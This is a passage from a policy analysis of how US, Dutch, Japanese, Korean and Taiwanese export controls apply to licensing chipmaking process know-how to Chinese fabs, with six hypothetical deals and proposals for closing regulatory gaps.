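- Packaging and testing don't count as production unless they change the technology level of the chip. A packaging licence like the one AMD gave Tongfu would therefore probably fall outside the rule.

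BIS presumes refusal for Chinese buyers and approval for plants in China that belong to American or allied companies. The one exception for Chinese buyers is that BIS considers an application case by case if a foreign-made item outside the rule does the same job. An American licensor could ask for that treatment by pointing to a comparable Korean or Taiwanese process. BIS could still refuse, and it is unclear whether one company's 14 nm process "performs the same function" as another's when their design rules differ.

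The November 2026 rule amended the same part of the regulations, but its summary describes no change to the provisions on advanced fabs.

A separate provision restricts "US persons", a term that covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, current to August 2026, applies this restriction to items outside the EAR. An American needs an export licence to send a wholly Korean recipe to a Chinese-owned 14 nm fab, or to authorise the transfer.

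However, the provision has a wide exclusion for individual Americans who work for a company based in the United States or an allied country, provided that no Chinese company holds a majority stake. An American engineer could therefore help with a transfer to China while working for Samsung or imec, but not while working for SMIC. BIS was evidently trying to avoid penalising allied companies for hiring Americans, and it left their own governments to regulate those companies' deals.

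The provision is also vague about advice given from experience, which is much of what makes a process transfer work. It lists shipping, transmitting and servicing items, and servicing includes maintenance and repair. An engineer who emails a recipe is transmitting technology, but it is unclear whether an engineer in a fab who suggests a lower etching pressure, from experience alone, is "servicing" anything.

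### Controls on the know-how itself

In September 2024 BIS added entry 3E905 to the control list. It covers the know-how for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, including process recipes. Exporters need a licence to send this know-how to any buyer in any country, except countries with matching controls. That exception is probably why the entry has not hindered IBM's work with Rapidus.

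This entry is the closest thing in the US rules to a control on process licensing itself. SMIC's 7 nm processes and N+3 use FinFETs, so the entry covers the generation after the ones Chinese fabs are now making.

FinFET processes have no entry of their own on the control list. Two older entries, 3E001 and 3E002, cover technology for making listed chips, such as powerful AI processors, and for making processor cores above a set performance. Both apply only to "required" technology, a test that much of a general-purpose foundry recipe would not meet. Whether these entries apply hardly matters for advanced Chinese fabs, because the fab rule covers them anyway, but it does matter for a fab that makes nothing below 28 nm.

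### When the seller is foreign

A foreign process comes under US rules if it contains enough American technology, as BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain. For China, the limit is 25% of the process's value. Suppose a Korean company values its process at $200 million, of which $40 million is know-how from an American partner. The American share is 20%, so the US rules don't apply. If the company had valued the know-how at $60 million, the share would be 30% and the rules would apply.

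Those values are matters of judgement, because know-how like this has no market price. The seller, which wants the sale to go ahead, makes the calculation and must send BIS a one-time report before relying on it. BIS may therefore learn of some foreign process licences in advance, but the report is based on the seller's own estimate.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) added two "direct product" rules for chipmaking equipment, one of them for equipment going to particular companies on the Entity List. Direct product rules cover foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, even when the goods contain none. The two new rules cover certain commodities, meaning physical goods, so they can apply to a deposition machine made in Singapore but not to a recipe for using it.

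BIS could have included technology. Its definition of a direct product includes processes, and the rule on AI chips already covers some foreign-made technology. Under that rule, a Chinese designer's production data for an AI chip can need an export licence before it is sent to a foundry in Taiwan, even if no American has handled it.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also concerns Chinese designers ordering chips from foreign foundries. It builds on BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). That earlier rule presumes that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted AI processor, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

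BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves designers in countries that need an export licence for AI chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster notes that the change also covers designers whose parent company is in one of those countries, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it through a subsidiary in Taiwan. Previously, TSMC could check a Chinese design's computing power itself and accept the order if that power was low enough. It has now halted affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains an export licence, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese designers can still generally use TSMC's 28 and 40 nm processes if the chip needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging.

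None of this restricts a process licence, because the rule covers chips made in foreign fabs, not know-how transferred to Chinese ones. But it probably makes such licences more valuable. Reuters reported that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November. Many of those orders will now go to SMIC or Hua Hong if either has the capacity, so a Chinese fab with a working 14 nm process has more potential customers than it had in October.

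### Six deals under the rules

The table applies these rules to six invented deals as of early December 2026. The answers cover US law only.

| Deal | US export licence needed? | Main rule | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US firm licenses a 14 nm process to SMIC | Yes, and refusal is likely | SMIC's Entity List entry, usually with the advanced-fab rule | Which standard BIS uses to judge the application |
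| A US firm licenses a 14 nm process to an unlisted Chinese fab | Almost certainly | Advanced-fab rule | A fab that has not yet made such chips |
| A Korean or Belgian firm licenses a 14 nm process to either buyer | Not if the process is under the 25% limit and never passes through the US | 25% limit; no direct-product rule for processes at 14 nm | How to value the American share |
| A US firm licenses only patents | No | Exclusion for patents | Unpublished applications and informal help |
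| A US firm licenses a 28 nm process with flat transistors | Yes for SMIC or any fab that also makes advanced chips; usually not for others | Entity List entry or advanced-fab rule | Technology for processor cores; military customers |
| A Chinese fab keeps using know-how it already has | No | None, because nothing is exported | Passing the know-how to another company or using it for a new purpose |

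In the first deal, the only real doubt is how BIS would judge the application. The advanced-fab rule doesn't apply to companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, because the listing itself covers them. BIS would apply the standard in a marked company's own entry, but would presume refusal under the fab rule for an unmarked company. An American firm would be unwise to count on this difference.

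The second deal shows a gap in the drafting. The rule covers fabs where production of advanced-node chips "occurs", and a fab buying its first 14 nm process isn't producing any yet. The licensor can't rely on this with much confidence, because BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something will very probably happen, and a company selling a 14 nm process would expect the buyer to run it. BIS can also tell a company in writing that a particular transaction needs an export licence, as it did in 2026 with suppliers of two Hua Hong sites. The rule would be harder to apply to a Chinese research company with no fab, like the one SMIC set up in 2015 to develop its 14 nm process. If such a company bought a process before anyone had decided where to run it, the licensor could honestly say it didn't know of any fab that would use it.

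The third deal is the biggest gap, and whether it needs a licence can depend on where the documents are. Anything in the United States comes under the EAR, whoever owns it. Samsung ran its 14 nm process in Texas as well as South Korea. Sending a copy of the documents to China from the Texas fab would need an export licence, while sending an identical copy from South Korea might not. Training Chinese engineers in Texas would also count as an export. SMIC's listing restricts only items under the EAR, so it makes no difference to a transfer that stays outside them.

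A Belgian seller would most likely be imec, which develops its processes with companies from many countries, including American ones. Imec may have trouble showing that the American share is under 25%. But it has no process in volume production to sell, so a buyer would get something closer to what UMC got from IBM than to what GlobalFoundries got from Samsung.

Patents are the simplest case. BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity* puts technology in a patent or a published application outside the rules, so a US firm can license its patents even to SMIC. The exclusion doesn't cover unpublished applications in general, and patent offices usually keep an application secret for about 18 months. If a company licensed its whole portfolio, present and future, and handed over unpublished applications, some of those documents could therefore be controlled. The patent licence itself would still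 need no export licence. It would be worth most to a foundry with foreign customers, who could otherwise be sued in their own markets.

Whether the 28 nm deal needs a US export licence depends on what else the buyer makes in the same building. An unlisted fab that makes only chips at 28 nm or larger can usually buy the process without an export licence, provided it doesn't supply the military. If the same fab also makes 7 nm chips, every document in the 28 nm process needs an export licence. Hua Hong, with its 7 nm work at Fab 6, is the obvious example. An American licensor would have to find out what else the site makes and keep checking, because a fab can add a more advanced line after the contract begins.

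The US government can do least about the last deal. The EAR applies to exports and to changes of user or purpose within a foreign country, and a Chinese fab that keeps running a recipe it received legally is doing neither. Passing the recipe to another Chinese company could in principle require an export licence, if enough of the recipe was still American. To enforce this, the US government would have to learn about the transfer and then prove how much of the current recipe came from the original, after years of changes by the fab's own engineers. New documents or answers to technical questions from the American side count as new exports, so the rules can cut off updates.

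BIS has been bolder with chips. Under the November rule, foreign data centres that already rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies must get an export licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. Even if those claims hold up, the threat depends on data centres needing new chips every few years, whereas a fab needs to obtain its process recipe only once.

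### Dutch, Japanese and Korean rules

The Dutch government has focused its export controls on chipmaking machines. In September 2023 it began requiring a licence to export advanced immersion lithography and some deposition equipment, and it later added more lithography models and measuring tools. The rules also cover software and technology for those machines, such as information needed to build them. They don't cover a chipmaker's recipe for a FinFET process, and no foundry in the Netherlands has one to sell.

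The rest of the European Union uses a common list of controlled items. National governments issue the export licences and can add items of their own. In Belgium the regions do this, so imec would apply to the government of Flanders. A government can also stop an unlisted export meant for weapons, but that power would be hard to use against a commercial licence for a 14 nm process. A process licence would therefore face the weakest review in Europe, though few companies there could offer an advanced one.

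Japan restricted 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, along with the technology for designing and making them. In 2024 it added gate-all-around technology, as Britain and several other governments did. They acted individually because the Wassenaar Arrangement can't add items to its lists without unanimous agreement, and Russia is a member. Japan's rule matters because Rapidus may one day have a 2 nm process that others want. In late 2024 Japan also began requiring companies to report planned transfers of certain sensitive technologies before they sign, even if the technology isn't on the control list.

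South Korea has the most direct control on process licensing. Its law on protecting industrial technology includes foundry process technology at 30 nm and below in a list of "national core technologies". A company that developed such a technology with government research money needs approval to sell or transfer it abroad. Other companies must notify the government first, and the minister can stop the deal on security grounds. If Samsung wanted to license its 14 nm process to SMIC, it would have to notify the South Korean government or get its approval, even if US rules didn't cover the deal.

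The Korean list is also wider than the American fab rule when measured by node name, because it includes 28 nm. Unlike the American rule, it was meant to protect Korean companies' lead over competitors everywhere, including those in the United States. The Korean government might therefore approve a sale that it judged harmless to Korean industry, even if Washington would have refused it.

Taiwan's rules are relevant because TSMC and UMC are based there. Taiwanese companies need permission for "technical cooperation" with Chinese companies, which includes supplying know-how or patents. In 2023 Taiwan also put chipmaking technology at 14 nm and below on a list of core technologies, and passing secrets about these technologies to China carries heavy criminal penalties.

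These rules make the third deal in the table less alarming than it looks under US law alone. Five companies outside China have made FinFET logic chips in volume at around 14 nm: Intel, GlobalFoundries, Samsung, TSMC and UMC. All five are in countries that already review or block such a sale to a Chinese buyer.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

The least burdensome change would be to require American companies to notify BIS before they license unpublished chipmaking know-how to a Chinese buyer at any node. This would add almost nothing at 14 nm and below, where companies already need an export licence, so it would mainly extend oversight to mature processes and packaging methods. Under such a rule, BIS could have reviewed AMD's agreement with Tongfu as a technology transfer before the plants changed hands, whether or not it had grounds to object.

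Notification would probably not overwhelm officials. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) report about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of the US programme on investment in Chinese technology, or about five a month for the chip and AI industries together, and process licences are rarer than investments. But officials might know about a deal and still be unable to stop it. BIS can demand an export licence by letter only if there is a risk of diversion to a restricted use, and licensing an ordinary 28 nm process to an ordinary fab might not present one.

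The government could refuse to approve process licences that never expire, or require a clause that ends the buyer's rights if the rules change. Companies would resist, with some reason, since a buyer like Tongfu would be reluctant to run its factories on a right that could lapse. Even if those rights ended, a fab's engineers would still know the process after the fab returned the documents, and a Chinese court may be unwilling to order a Chinese fab to stop production.

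A term limit has some force when the buyer does business abroad or wants something further from the seller. SMIC's 2009 settlement with TSMC is a useful model. It attached a financial cost to a breach, and SMIC, listed in Hong Kong with customers overseas, had assets that foreign courts could reach. BIS could attach similar conditions to the export licences it grants, such as an end date for technical support or a payment if the know-how moves to another fab. These conditions would be easier to enforce than a clause requiring the buyer to give up know-how it has already learned.

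The allied governments that matter most already have the legal power to stop a process licence at 14 nm and below, but they lack a shared view of when to use it. They could agree to consult each other before approving a licence, and not to approve one that another government in the agreement has refused. That would address the undercutting that cost American toolmakers sales around 2000. European governments would also have to add FinFET process technology to their control lists, which should be fairly easy because few European companies sell any.

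The US could instead act alone by extending its direct-product rules to process technology or by lowering the 25% limit to zero, which is roughly what the November rule does for AI chips in data centres. Either change would bring nearly every foreign process under US law, since few chipmakers have developed one without American software or tools. It would also offend the governments whose help the US needs to restrict tools, and it would only block sales that Korea and Taiwan can already block. The case for it would be much stronger if Korea and Taiwan started approving such sales.

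**Investment rules.** Since January 2025, American companies have had to report some investments in Chinese chipmaking to the Treasury and avoid others. The rules include joint ventures, so they would now cover a deal like AMD's with Hygon, whether AMD contributed money or designs. They would also cover taking shares in a Chinese fab as payment for know-how. They would not cover licensing a process for cash, and the Treasury said in 2023 that it didn't intend them to cover intellectual property licensing in itself.

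Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025, and the Treasury is taking comments on the new regulations until 7 December 2026. Covering contributed technology explicitly would mostly duplicate the EAR for American know-how, but it would add what the EAR leaves out, such as patents or a process that an American company's foreign subsidiary developed abroad. Those cases are narrow, but a company trying to avoid the export rules would look for such a structure.

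The CHIPS Act of 2022 set a precedent for restricting technology licensing through subsidy conditions. The government can take back a subsidy if the recipient knowingly enters joint research or technology licensing on sensitive technology with a company the government considers a security concern. The Commerce Department's regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Joint research*, protects ordinary business by not counting process work as joint research if its only purpose is to let a company use a foundry or packaging service for an existing product. GlobalFoundries and the American operations of Samsung and TSMC have all received awards. How much the rule restricts the parent companies' deals in Asia depends on the terms of each award.

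### What the objections are worth

Lost revenue, the most common objection to export controls, is a weak argument against controlling process licences. AMD's total fee from Hygon was less than 1.5% of what the three largest American toolmakers sold to China in 2024. A company like GlobalFoundries might regret losing the chance to sell an old 28 nm process, but there is no sign that such sales are a large business.

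The November rule on foundries is disruptive because it affects a large volume of everyday trade, whereas a control on process licences would affect a handful of contracts. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, describes a threat to chips for phones, televisions and cars, because designers now have to prove that their products aren't restricted. In the Korean newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) expects harm to Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies, which had used BIS's approved packagers as a fast track for orders from third countries.

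Foreign substitutes are a serious objection to controlling process licences at 28 nm, but a minor one at 14 nm. Few companies can sell a FinFET process such as 14 nm, and their governments mostly don't want them to sell it to China. At 28 nm there are more sellers, the technology is about 15 years old, and SMIC has offered its own version since 2015. If the US government blocked an American 28 nm licence to an unlisted Chinese fab, the fab could still get a process from SMIC, though it might be worse and take longer.

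One argument against a ban is that it gives up leverage over Chinese companies, which have a reason to behave well if they depend on an American licensor. That leverage lasts only while the buyer is still waiting for something. AMD has some influence over Tongfu because it keeps sending orders, but a licensor has hardly any once it has delivered a finished process and been paid. Someone who cares about leverage should therefore prefer staged deliveries and continuing support to a one-off transfer, and should worry more about a perpetual licence than a refused one.

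The hardest objection to assess is that refusing licences makes Chinese companies develop their own technology faster. SMIC's history gives this objection little support. The company spent more on research after it licensed IBM's process, and it started work on 14 nm while foreign partners were still willing to help, five years before it was added to the Entity List.

The licence that SMIC is reportedly giving Hua Hong on the Chinese government's orders is better evidence for the objection. If the report is right, the controls helped create a Chinese licensor, since the government would have had less need to force the two companies to cooperate if it could have counted on TSMC for 7 nm chips. But the restrictions behind that decision were on foreign chips and tools. No government is known to have blocked a foreign company's offer to license a 7 nm process to Hua Hong.
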